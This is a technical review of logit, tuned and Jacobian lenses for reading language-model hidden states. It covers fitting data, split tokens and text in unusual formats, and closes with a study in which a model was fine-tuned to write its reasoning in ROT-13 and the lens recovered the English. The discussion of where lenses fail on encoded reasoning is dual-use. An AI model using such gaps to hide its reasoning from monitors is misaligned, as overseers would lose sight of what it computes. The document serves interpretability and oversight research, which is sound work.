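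The usual check on a tuned lens, which compares its loss on training text with its loss on held-out text, would not detect this. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) trained lenses on 226 million tokens of SlimPajama, which includes web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and code from GitHub, and used this check to show that they had not overfitted. The check is sound for text of these kinds, but the held-out text came from the same collection. If that collection contains almost no reversed sentences, the comparison will not show how the lenses handle them.

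Some researchers use lenses on inputs much further from their training text. *What do your logits know?* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, such as whether a noisy picture contains a grey sphere. Its tuned lenses were trained and evaluated for accuracy on the Pile. That evaluation doesn't cover readings on image questions, though they may well be good. *Surrogate Fidelity* was more cautious and trained its lenses on a separate portion of the yes/no questions it was studying.

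### Answers in place of intermediate steps

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, which causes a different error that unlimited training text would not remove. Suppose the toy model's input often includes riddles like "What chases the animal that purrs?" Partway through, the model has computed the intermediate answer, "cat", and its state is (2, 0, 0). The logit lens gives "cat" probability 0.79. The final state is (0, 3, 0), and the model answers "dog". If every "cat" state in the training text led to "dog", the best translator would map axis 1 to axis 2, and the tuned lens would give "dog" probability 0.91 at the intermediate state. This would match the final output perfectly but would not show that the model had computed "cat" first.

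In real text, "cat" leads to many different outputs, so the replacement can't be this simple. But a state with thousands of dimensions contains many clues about the output besides the intermediate word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then shows the most likely token of that kind at every layer. On the "Mars" prompt, it would detect that the answer is a colour and show "red", possibly before the model has identified the planet.

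The six-part comparison in the same work gives this some support. Gurnee and colleagues counted an intermediate word as found if it reached the top $k$ tokens at any layer, and combined the results over a range of $k$. This scoring is generous because one good layer is enough and wrong words aren't penalized, yet the tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two of the six sets, those based on associations and on poetry. In these sets the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that has learned to predict the next token is unlikely to show anything else. The same problem is likely when reading a cipher message at its final punctuation mark.

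Gurnee and colleagues observed a similar fault in a second method, which suggests that the target causes it, rather than some detail of the tuned lens. Their template lens gives each of about 12,700 common words its own direction. For each word, Claude writes short passages that stop just before the word would appear. The researchers average the model's hidden states at the end of these passages, subtract the average over other words, and adjust for coordinates that tend to vary together. Like the tuned lens, this method connects a state with the output that follows it, and it also sometimes showed the answer too soon, in early layers, though the researchers don't say how often.

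### Would training on the unusual format help?

Training the translators on ROT-13 would give them examples of the states missing from their current training text. In the toy model, the third number would no longer always be zero, so training would determine the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the model's output at the positions in the training text.

If the model is translating the cipher, and training uses only positions where an English answer comes next, the translator learns to map the state (0, 0, 2) to "cat". But if the model is writing cipher, or just reading it, the next token is usually another cipher fragment, so the translator learns to map the "cat" state to that fragment. The English word then disappears from the reading even though the model has deciphered it. The constant $b_\ell$ also shifts towards the most common cipher fragments. So in most natural set-ups, training on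 the unusual format would supply the missing directions but also make the output more likely to hide the content of interest.

No choice of training text would fix one kind of error. If plain text uses axis 3 for "fish" and the cipher uses it for "cat", no single translator can decode both correctly. The model can still distinguish them because attention in later layers brings in information from the surrounding text. The translator can't use that information because it works on one state at a time.

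An informal experiment on CODI illustrates how much the choice of training states can matter, though it is too weak to settle the question. CODI trains a model to do part of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. The experiment used a version based on Llama 3.2 1B, which produces six of these vectors, called latent steps, before it answers. The experimenter trained one set of translators on the model's ordinary text states and another on the latent vectors, then looked for the answers to school arithmetic problems in the readings. Contrary to expectation, the translators trained on the latent vectors did worse than those trained on text states.

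The experimenter's explanation is that the latent vectors are laid out much like ordinary text states, so a lens trained on text already suits them. A lack of training data is at least as plausible. The text translators were trained on 500 problems over three passes. If the translators trained on latent vectors used the same 500 problems, they had 3,000 vectors from which to learn more than four million parameters per layer.

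A more basic problem is that the write-up gets its main example wrong. A team of 3 recruits 5 more members, and then every member recruits 2 people. The correct total is 24, but the write-up gives 10 and counts the appearance of "10" as a success for the text-trained tuned lens. The plain logit lens showed 8, the size of the team after the first round, and 16, the number of people who join in the second, but never 10. Perhaps the model itself answered 10, in which case the tuned lens correctly predicted a wrong output while the logit lens showed the right intermediate steps. That would fit the pattern in Claude, but it is one example.

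The same experiment compared translators trained on different subsets of the latent steps. Those trained on steps 2, 4 and 6 gave more words and line breaks. Those trained on steps 1, 3 and 5 gave only numbers, even for the vector that precedes the latent reasoning. When the training used only steps 3 and 5, the "10" disappeared. Translators trained on all the latent vectors tended to mirror the final layer, which the experimenter took as a sign of overfitting. But translators are trained to match the final layer, so one that had learned its task well could look the same.

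### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens avoids training on the final output. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues compute the average derivative

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

and then apply the usual last steps:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Each derivative measures how much a number in the final state, at position $t$ or any later position, would change if one number in the state at position $t$ rose slightly. These rates for every pair of numbers form a matrix, and $J_\ell$ is the average of such matrices over many positions and prompts. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the derivatives at the second-to-last layer because the last one sometimes added noise.

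The tuned lens learns which outputs tend to accompany a state, whereas the Jacobian lens measures which outputs a change in the state tends to cause. In the cat riddle, a push towards "cat" makes the model more likely to answer "dog". But in most other texts, it presumably makes the model more likely to write "cat" at some point, and the average mainly reflects those texts. Barez and colleagues note that the Jacobian lens is meant to describe how the present state influences outputs, not to guess the next token, and that it works best within a certain range of layers.

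The derivative of a constant is zero, so the Jacobian lens has no equivalent of $b_\ell$. In the earlier "fish" example, every state had an extra 3 on axis 3. If the later layers remove it by subtracting a fixed 3, the derivative is the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens reads "cat" as "fish" just as the logit lens does. This may be one reason the Jacobian lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens in most of Claude's layers.

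The tuned lens learns nothing about axis 3 if the third number is always zero in the text. The Jacobian lens does get a value for axis 3, because a derivative measures what would happen if the number changed, even if it never does. If later layers always move content from axis 3 to axis 1, the Jacobian lens will correctly read the cipher's "cat". But this lens also depends on its text, because later layers might move the content only when the surrounding text is a cipher. Derivatives taken on plain text would then miss the move, and the lens would again return "fish".

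Lenses are usually fitted on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. As few as ten sequences were enough for their lens to beat the logit and tuned lenses on their tests. Leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, or positions where the next token is punctuation, did not meaningfully improve the lens. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which compares ways of finding hidden behaviours in models, fits its Jacobian lenses on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

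These variations all stay within ordinary text, so larger differences could still have a large effect. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested a bigger change by fitting lenses on different languages and applying them to identical hidden states. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese Jacobian lenses gave different top tokens on every prompt, while refitting a lens in the same language changed the top token on at most 10% of prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, disagreement reached 87% between English and German Jacobian lenses and 94% between English and Chinese ridge lenses. Ridge lenses are another fitted type, so the problem isn't specific to lenses that use derivatives.

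Two lenses can favor different tokens that mean the same thing, since "dog" and its German translation are separate entries in the vocabulary. To check for this, He and colleagues broke the scores into features that different tokens share. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each token's row of the unembedding from at most 256 features in a large dictionary. A token's score is then approximately the sum of the contributions from its features. For example, on a sentence about a programmer who reproduced a crash and filed a report, the logit lens scored "bug" far above "insect", and the features that contributed most to the difference concerned software defects.

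By this measure, the English and German lenses on Qwen agreed much better. At one layer, the same feature contributed most to both lenses' top tokens on 81% of prompts. For the English and Chinese lenses on Ministral, the figure was up to 78%. So changing the fitting text often changed the words in the reading but not the main feature behind them. These figures come from selected layers, and the features are only an approximation. Across six models, 72–81% of the score differences that He and colleagues tested had the correct sign and less than 50% error when rebuilt from the features.

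This seriously complicates inferring the language of a model's computation from the language of a reading. It also affects tests on ciphers. If a lens fitted on English shows an English word while the model processes ROT-13, the word may appear in English rather than some other form because of the text used to fit the lens.

Two of the six sets in Gurnee and colleagues' comparison used less standard input, one multilingual and the other with typos. On both, the Jacobian lens found the intermediate word considerably more often than the logit lens, while its lead was small on multi-step questions and associations. In a prompt that asks in Chinese for the opposite of "small", both lenses show "opposite" and then "big" or "large" in English before the Chinese answer. The Jacobian lens also shows "Chinese" one layer earlier than the logit lens does, whereas the tuned lens shows the answer without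 any intermediate words first. None of the six sets consists of encoded or reversed text. Reading a typo probably takes a model much less additional computation than undoing a cipher, so good results on typos don't automatically carry over to encoded text.

### Attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of Gurnee and colleagues' findings on an open model. His replication is part of a set of invited responses, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026).

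*JLence*, a reproduction that ran on a laptop, covers four models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 families. One test uses a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and tracks how highly each lens ranks "Paris" among all tokens, with 0 as the top rank:

| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2–4 in layers 7–13 | 173–7,962 in middle layers, until about layer 22 |
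| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–61 in layers 8–10 | 50,000–120,000 in middle layers, until about layer 22 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 89 in layers 7–8 | 5,000–192,000 in middle layers, until about layer 18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 by layer 25 | 4,000–150,000 in middle layers, until layer 31 |

The differences are large, but they come from a single prompt whose final answer is also "Paris". They show that the Jacobian lens displayed the answer earlier, which is not quite the same as revealing an unspoken step. The unspoken step, "France", also appeared, as the top reading at layer 6 of the smallest model and at ranks 1 to 3 in layers 25–40 of the largest.

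On ordinary next-token prediction, the logit lens matched or beat the Jacobian lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Jacobian lens did better. At layer 19, its top token matched the model's own 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. This differs from the result on Claude. The better lens therefore varies by model and layer, and a result from one model isn't enough to choose a lens for another.

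*JLence* reports that five of the six main findings held up. The exception was the claim that removing the Jacobian lens's directions harms deliberate reasoning but leaves routine abilities intact. In Gemma-2-9B, removing them lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for an equal number of random directions. *JLence* attributes the failure to the models' smaller size and a simpler way of choosing the directions, but doesn't test either explanation. It also found that the early working layers were noisy with small fitting sets and visibly clearer with a larger sample of Wikipedia text. Gurnee and colleagues' finding that ten sequences are enough for Claude may therefore not apply to small models.

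*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article that includes a small test, gave Gemma-3-4B the beginning of a statement about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 of 34 and ranked it first in layers 22–24. The logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26. This result also comes from a single prompt, but here the word is an intermediate step that the model does not output.

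An informal experiment on GPT-2 was less favourable to the Jacobian lens. It compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own top next token on 60 held-out prompts. The Jacobian lens ranked it lower at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the two practically tied at the remaining layer. In the early layers of the small model, the Jacobian lens gave the token a median rank in the thousands, while the logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. The first fit used only 30 sequences, but a refit on 150 gave almost the same result.

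The Jacobian lens's worse next-token prediction doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who found the same thing on Claude and attribute it to the lens's purpose. A second test is more relevant, because the lens is supposed to reflect later outputs as well. The experimenter scored how much probability each lens gave to tokens up to five places ahead, and the Jacobian lens was worse at every distance. But both tests score only words that appear in the text, so they don't measure whether the lens finds an intermediate word that the model never writes, which is the main advantage Gurnee and colleagues claim for it. GPT-2 is also unusually favourable to the logit lens, and both versions tested are tiny by current standards. The experiment still gives a good reason not to assume that the Jacobian lens improves readings on every model.

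Two of its side results are relevant to lenses in general. The seemingly minor decision to leave the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the fit improved the average rank in early layers about twentyfold, from 8,320 to 408, though the lens still lost. A similar change made no meaningful difference on Claude. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the values in $J_\ell$, the lens appeared to win at 7 of 11 layers, but only because it predicted common tokens. Across all 60 prompts, its top readings contained only nine different tokens, all filler such as commas and spaces. A good average score can therefore come from readings that hardly depend on the input.

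## What do the lenses show when words are split into unusual tokens?

Splitting a word into unusual tokens changes the model's input without changing the text, which makes it a controlled test of a lens. If a model answers a question equally well when "cat" is split into "c / at", its hidden states probably represent the word at some point, and a good lens should show it there. In the main experiments the word often appeared, but only after the researchers replaced the lens's output matrix with the input embedding. Even then, the readings missed many words the models seem to have understood.

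### How well models cope

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the questions more finely than the models' own tokenizers would. They used random splits in one version and single characters in another. None of the models had seen such splits in training, yet they kept most of their normal scores on average:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
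|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Scores generally fell as words were split into smaller pieces. Models that scored higher with normal tokenization also kept a larger share of their scores. Today's much stronger models may therefore keep even more, but this extrapolates from three small models.

Base models, which have had no chat training, behave very differently. Given a question split into single characters, they produced text such as "I aam glade". At best, about 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common English words. They still recognised the input, though. When Zheng and colleagues asked the Llama-3.1-8B base model to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, it succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for the chat version. Given a real typo and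 a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, both versions were close to chance at picking the misspelling. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models understand the split words but take them for misspellings. A base model then continues in the same style, while a chat model has learned to reply fluently whatever the question looks like.

This matters for the logit lens and the tuned lens because their late readings approach the model's output. After character-level text, a base model's late readings would probably contain misspelled fragments, even if the model had recognised every word. Because these fragments would accurately reflect what the model is about to write, they would be a poor guide to what it has understood.

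### Reading the current word

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer normally keeps as one token and split them into two to five pieces, such as "ca / ts" for "cats". Each word came from a Wikipedia article, and the model also received the 100 tokens before it. The researchers then looked for the recognised word directly in the hidden state at the last piece.

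Because the standard logit lens predicts the next word instead of naming the current one, Kaplan and colleagues replaced the unembedding with the input embedding. With $W_E$ for the matrix whose rows are the tokens' input vectors, the reading is

$$\text{softmax}(W_E\, h_\ell)$$

The top token is the one whose input vector best matches the hidden state. If the model has rebuilt "cats" in roughly the form it would have received from the single token, the top token is "cats". Long input vectors could in principle rank first too often, because the score depends on length as well as direction. A version that compared only directions gave nearly identical results.

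The readings became accurate at about layer 8 of 32. At layer 15, the original word was the top token in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words came top in at least one layer. Accuracy fell again in later layers. Kaplan and colleagues think this may be because the state shifts towards predicting the next token.

The model can't have relied mainly on the preceding 100 tokens to infer the word, since the results were only slightly worse without them. The results are also unlikely to reflect a prediction of the next word, because Llama-2-7B has separate input and output matrices, so a state that predicts "cats" need not resemble the input vector for "cats".

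Typos produced a weaker version of the same result. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, which usually makes the tokenizer split the word, as when "develoment" becomes "de / vel / oment". The correctly spelled word was the top token in about 40% of cases at the best layer, and in 66% of cases in at least one layer. A reading of "development" for this input is right because it shows the model's correction, although someone checking the lens only against the literal input would count it as an error.

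The figures for "at least one layer" make the lens look better than it is, since they count a success if the top token is correct at any of the 32 layers. Someone reading an unknown text can't tell which of the 32 top tokens is correct, so the single-layer figures are closer to what a user would get.

### Words with no token of their own

Like the standard lenses, this reading can't return a word that has no single token in the vocabulary. For example, the tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un / h / appiness", in which case the whole word has no row to match. The same is often true of rare words, names and technical terms.

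Kaplan and colleagues read these words with Patchscopes. They used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" and inserted the hidden state from the word's last piece in place of X. If the model writes out all the pieces of "unhappiness", that one vector must have held enough information to identify the word. Llama-2-7B repeated 64% of words from states in layers 5 to 7, and about another 13% from a state in some other layer. It did not repeat the remaining 22.6% from any layer.

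Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the model has no stored representation of the words that never passed the test. That may be true of some of them, but the test also requires the model to use a middle-layer state as an input vector and then spell out the word. A word represented in a different layout could fail at either step.

The success rate also depends heavily on the text. With a similar prompt, the method recovered 72.9% of the multi-token words tried from English Wikipedia, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts and only 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. The figures for English words are therefore a poor guide to other languages. Model behaviour also varies between languages, as the title of *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) indicates.

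An experiment supports the idea that a model can use the recovered vectors as words. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into new vocabulary entries for Llama-2-7B and left the rest of the model unchanged. Next-token accuracy on Wikipedia text was 51.9%, compared with 52.2% for the original vocabulary. When each new entry was instead the average of its pieces' vectors, accuracy was only 47.3%. The converted vectors received some further training, so this isn't a test of the raw hidden states.

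### Whole questions in single characters

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split entire questions into characters, a larger disturbance than splitting one word in an otherwise normal passage. They used three chat models and four sets of multiple-choice questions on science and common sense: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenbookQA.

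They also read the states through the input embedding, but scored the readings more generously than Kaplan and colleagues. At each layer they collected the top five tokens at every character position. The recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear anywhere in this collection:

$$R^{(\ell)} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}|}{|\mathcal{T}|}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of different tokens that the normal tokenizer would produce, and $\mathcal{P}^{(\ell)}$ is the set of all the top-five tokens at layer $\ell$. For "the cat sat", the score is two thirds if "the" and "cat" appear somewhere and "sat" doesn't. The table gives each model's range over the four question sets, using the layer with the highest recovery score:

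| Model | Recovery score | Normal accuracy | Points lost with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.7–96.8% | 80.7–96.8% | 3.5–7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.1–55.4% | 85.3–95.6% | 2.3–9.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.9–71.2% | 73.9–88.6% | 30.8–35.8 |

Whether the lens can read a word is not a good measure of whether the model can use it. Qwen had the lowest recovery score, with the lens finding only about half its tokens, but it lost about as little accuracy as Gemma. Llama had a higher recovery score than Qwen on every question set and lost far more accuracy. Within Llama, the two question sets with the highest recovery scores had the largest losses. Three models and four question sets are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the score doesn't rank models by how well they cope.

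In Qwen, the best recovery score fell from 86% for tokens of two characters to 63% for four characters and 39% for five or more, while Llama still had 72% for the longest group. Long tokens tend to carry the subject of a question. Qwen couldn't have answered so well without getting most of what it needed from them, yet the lens missed the majority. Perhaps Qwen rebuilds these words in a form that its input embedding doesn't match. It might also work with parts of words, or infer the missing ones from the answer options.

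Yang and colleagues also tested other models. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 had stronger recovery in the early layers and lost less accuracy on ARC-Easy: 24.5 points at 1.5B parameters, 6.7 at 3B and 2.3 at 7B. Gemma-2 showed the same trend. But Mistral-7B lost 58.4 points, even though its recovery curves were broadly similar to those of Qwen2.5-7B. So early-layer readings may help compare two sizes of one model, but they fail badly for comparing models from different families.

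### Could tied weights explain the differences?

Gemma-2-9B has tied input and output matrices, so reading through the input embedding is almost the same as using the logit lens, and the score can count a prediction as a recovered word. For example, if the model has just read the last letter of "the" and predicts "cat", then "cat" is among the top five tokens, and the score counts it as recovered before the model has read any of its letters. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output matrices, so the score would not count most of its predictions.

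The Qwen family provides some evidence against this explanation. The 7B version had the strongest early recovery, even though it doesn't tie its weights and the 1.5B and 3B versions do. Tying therefore isn't enough to produce a high score. But the models also differ in size, so tying could still account for part of the gap between Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B. Yang and colleagues don't say whether Llama-3.2-3B ties its weights.

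A stricter version of the score addresses part of the problem by counting a word only when it appears in the top five at one of its own characters. This excludes predictions made before the word begins and many of the chance matches that come from pooling hundreds of candidates. Recovery scores were slightly lower under this rule, but the order of the models and the shapes of the curves stayed the same. So most of Gemma's high score does not come from counting words in the wrong place. The general results also held for random splits and, in Gemma, for lists of 1 to 20 top tokens.

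### Removing the recovered word

A readable word might still be a by-product that the model never uses. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing the word's direction from the hidden states at its characters:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j - \langle h_j, w_t\rangle\, w_t$$

Here $h_j$ is the state at character $j$, and $w_t$ is the output vector for the whole token $t$. The angle brackets give how far the state points along that vector. If "cat" corresponds to (1, 0, 0), a state of (2, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 0), which removes the "cat" component and leaves the rest. The researchers applied this removal at every layer from a chosen one to the last.

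In all three models, accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in early layers, around the point where words first became readable. The later the removal started, the less accuracy fell, until the effect nearly disappeared. In Llama, removing tokens in the early layers did great damage even though only about a quarter of them were readable there, while removing them in later layers, where most were readable, had little effect.

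Yang and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the words it recovers early and has finished using them by the time the others appear. This would fit how attention works, because once later positions have copied the information they use from the letters of "cat", changing the states at those letters can't affect the answer much. It would also explain why Llama's highest recovery score is so uninformative, since the model reaches it in layers where the readable words no longer matter.

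The evidence for this account is weaker than it looks, because almost any harmful edit would do more damage if it started earlier. A removal that starts at layer 2 includes every change made by one that starts at layer 20, plus 18 more layers of interference. Yang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, which is to remove a random direction over the same layers and characters. Without it, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from losing the word and how much from repeatedly altering early states.

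The lens finds "cat" with the word's input embedding, but the experiment deletes the word's output vector. This makes no difference in Gemma, where the two vectors are the same. In Qwen2.5-7B they are separate and may be nearly perpendicular, as Lopardo and colleagues found in an untied OLMo-1B. If so, deleting the output vector removes about 0.01% of the component that the lens detected. The drop in Qwen's accuracy may be evidence that output directions matter, but it is very weak evidence about the words in the readings.

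The formula removes the direction exactly only if $w_t$ has length 1. If the length were 2, the formula would subtract four times the component and leave the state pointing strongly the other way, which could itself do harm.

Kaplan and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on a different part of the model. Besides attention, each layer has a feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time and adds its result to the hidden state. They split words such as "eating" into "eat / ing" and identified the feed-forward updates that decoded to the whole word when read with the input embedding. These occurred in about 5% of layers. Deleting them reduced recovery of the word from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little or no effect.

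That result shows only that the updates make the word readable. To test whether they affect behaviour, Kaplan and colleagues split the names of countries and had the model complete "The capital of … is". It was right 95% of the time with whole names and 88% with split ones. Deleting random updates lowered this to 74%, and deleting the updates that read as the country's name lowered it to 41%. The 33-point difference between the two deletions is reasonable evidence that the model uses the updates that read as the name.

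Some doubt remains, because deleting a whole update removes everything in it, including facts about the country unrelated to its spelling. The selected updates may also sit in more important layers than the random ones. Deleting a random update from the same layer, or editing only the word's direction, would make a closer comparison.

### Blocking attention between a word's letters

Yang and colleagues also ran an intervention that used no word vector. They blocked attention among characters of the same word and left all other attention in place, because the model can combine the letters of "France" only through attention.

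Blocking from the early layers onward greatly reduced accuracy in all three models, while blocking only the later layers reduced it much less. Blocking just the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores. So what the lens detects depends on the letters being combined early, as we'd expect if it detects recovered words.

In the most vivid example, the model was asked for the capital of France, with the question given in characters. Normally it assigned "Paris" a probability of 0.9998. When the researchers blocked attention only among the letters of "France", "Paris" fell to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still answered with capital cities, so the change hadn't broken it altogether, but it seems to have lost the information about which country the question named.

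This is one prompt, and the main results lack a comparison that blocks an equal amount of attention between other characters. The test also can't show what form the recovered word takes, because blocking attention would damage the model whether it stores "France" along its input vector or in some unrelated direction. The test shows that joining the letters matters, but it doesn't establish whether the model goes on to use the lens's version of the word.

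Word recovery also doesn't account for everything a model does with separate characters. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, character-level input raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Grouping the digits of long numbers from the right instead of the left raised its accuracy at arithmetic from 36.5% to 70.2%. These gains would be hard to explain if the model only rebuilt its usual tokens and then carried on as normal. Information about the individual pieces must survive for at least some tasks, and a lens that displays only the whole word would miss it.

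### The word can be present before it is readable

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared hidden states directly instead of using vocabulary readings. They gave a model the same word whole and split into pieces, then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the state for the whole word, which they called canonicity. Both states came from the same layer, close to the end of the network, so differences in how layers represent information didn't affect the comparison.

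Canonicity predicts behaviour fairly well. In Llama-2-7B, the top next token after a split word was the same as after the whole word 78% of the time for the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time for the lowest fifth.

Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find the layer at which the model combines a word's pieces. For example, Llama-2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from "po / or" but rebuilds "error" badly from "err / or". They copied the state at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and let the model continue. If the later states then resembled those for "poor", the copied state must already have contained what the model needed to identify the word. For words in two pieces, copying after layer 2 was enough to achieve 80% of the possible effect. For words in six pieces, it took until layer 6 to reach that level.

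The input-embedding readings in the same model weren't accurate until about layer 8, and they peaked at layer 15. The gap is large, though only approximate because the two studies used different words and measures. The information that identifies a split word seems to be present several layers before the lens can show it. A blank or wrong reading at layer 4 is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't recognised the word.

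This timing varies between models. In the six models with rotary position encoding, a common way of representing token order, the 80% point came within the first few layers. In five older models that learn a separate vector for each position, including GPT-2, it came between layers 5 and 10. A reader comparing two models' readings at the same layer could easily mistake this difference for a difference in understanding.

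Busigin and Pinter included the kind of control that the direction-removal experiment lacks. When they copied only the output of layer 1's attention from the successful word's run into the badly split word's run, the second run matched the first's next-token prediction 27.6% of the time, up from 3.5%. Copying the same component from an unrelated word gave 3.9%. They also made the same change between ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", where it closed 6.2% of the gap between the two runs, compared with 50.8% for split words. The effect is therefore mostly specific to joining the pieces of a split word.

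Busigin and Pinter's results don't fit easily with Kaplan and colleagues' description of the feed-forward networks as retrieving a stored word, beginning around layers 3 and 4. Busigin and Pinter found that the important feed-forward updates happen in the first few layers, and that deleting any single later update barely changed the final state. Strengthening or weakening the layer 1 update changed the result smoothly, with no sudden switch from failure to success, which they take as evidence against a simple lookup. The later updates might make the word easier to read and help with facts such as capital cities without being needed to identify the word, but neither study tests this.

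The method works only for words that have a single token, and it counts a split as a failure if the model represents the word properly but in an unusual way. Both limits also apply to the input-embedding lens.

### Good and bad places to cut

Two splits of the same word can lead to very different predictions. Llama-2-7B predicts nearly the same continuations after "ad / vanced" as after "advanced". After "advance / d", it treats the "d" as the start of a new word and predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". Similarly, its predictions after "sh / own" are like those after "shown", but after "show / n" it predicts "ights", as though the "n" had started "nights".

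An average recovery rate of 80% could mean that every word is slightly unreliable, or that most cuts work and a few fail completely. The examples suggest that at least some failures are complete. They also show that cutting a word near a meaningful boundary doesn't guarantee success, since "advance / d" looks more sensible to a reader than "ad / vanced".

Training gradually makes the model less sensitive to how text is split into tokens. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) tracked OLMo-2-7B through training and measured how far resplitting a programming prompt shifted the hidden state at its last token. The shift shrank over training in every layer the paper shows except the last, where it grew. Prompts with typos followed the same pattern.

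The exception matters for lenses because the last set of states differs from the one before it only by the final normalisation, which the logit lens and the tuned lens apply to every state they read. Two states that look similar inside the network may therefore give less similar readings. However, Jain and colleagues measured absolute distances without adjusting for vector length, so some of both trends may come from changes in scale.

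The experiments with the input embedding mostly don't measure how well the standard lenses work on split words. After a good cut, we expect the logit lens to behave much as it does on the whole word, at least in late layers, because the model's final predictions are nearly the same. After "advance / d", it should show "raft" near the end of the network, and a tuned lens might show it earlier. Both readings would then accurately reflect the model's prediction, even though the model had processed the word incorrectly.

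## What do the lenses show when text is encoded or reversed?

In one study of one specially trained model, the logit lens could show an English word before the model wrote it in a simple letter cipher. Evidence about ciphers that a model only reads is much weaker, and there seem to be no published tests of either lens on Base64, hexadecimal or reversed text.

### A model that reasons in ROT-13

The main test comes from Fang and Marks's *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, to write its reasoning in ROT-13 and its final answer in English. They then gave it 50 two-step questions. One question described the first American woman in space and asked for the capital of her birth state, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California before answering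 "Sacramento".

The model answered 72% of the questions correctly. In its reasoning, it named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling mistakes, which were common. The 72% is approximate because the answer key has errors. For example, it lists Elizabeth Blackwell as born in New York and Ken Kesey as born in Oregon, but she was born in England and he was born in Colorado. These errors don't affect the lens results, because Fang and Marks scored those against the model's own reasoning.

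ROT-13 turns "Albany" into "Nyonal", which the model writes in fragments. For each cipher word, the researchers checked whether the lens's top token was the English for the word the model was completing. Accuracy peaked around layer 58 of 80. After that, cipher must replace the English, because the final state has to give the next cipher fragment a high score. Lincroft and colleagues likewise note that later layers may overwrite an earlier layer's top token.

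### Readings at layers 40 and 60

One question asked for the capital of the state where the US president in 1905 was born. At one point the model writes, in cipher, that it knows the capital of New York. Fang and Marks print the readings for the whole passage, with repeated words removed, and these are the parts that seem to correspond:

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, converted to English | I know that the capital of New York is Albany |
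| Layer 40 | easy know elf bahwa Od state en state ost fist cities |
| Layer 60 | know 績 rằng state many capital capt ital city New NY Albany ork |

"Albany" appears many times in the full layer 60 transcript and never in the layer 40 one. The layer 40 transcript still has some relevant words, including "President", "Roosevelt" and "New York", but a reader who didn't know the question would struggle to reconstruct the argument from them.

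The sequence "capital capt ital" probably appears because the model writes "pncvgny", the encoded form of "capital", in several pieces. Once it has written the encoded form of "cap", only "ital" remains. If this interpretation is right, the lens shows the English for the part of the word the model has not yet written.

Some of the apparent noise is also meaningful. "Bahwa" and "rằng" are the Indonesian and Vietnamese words for "that", the word the model was writing at this point. Both count as errors if only the English translation is scored as correct. The researchers compare their result with earlier findings that multilingual models' middle layers lean towards a dominant language, but these two words show that the readings weren't purely English.

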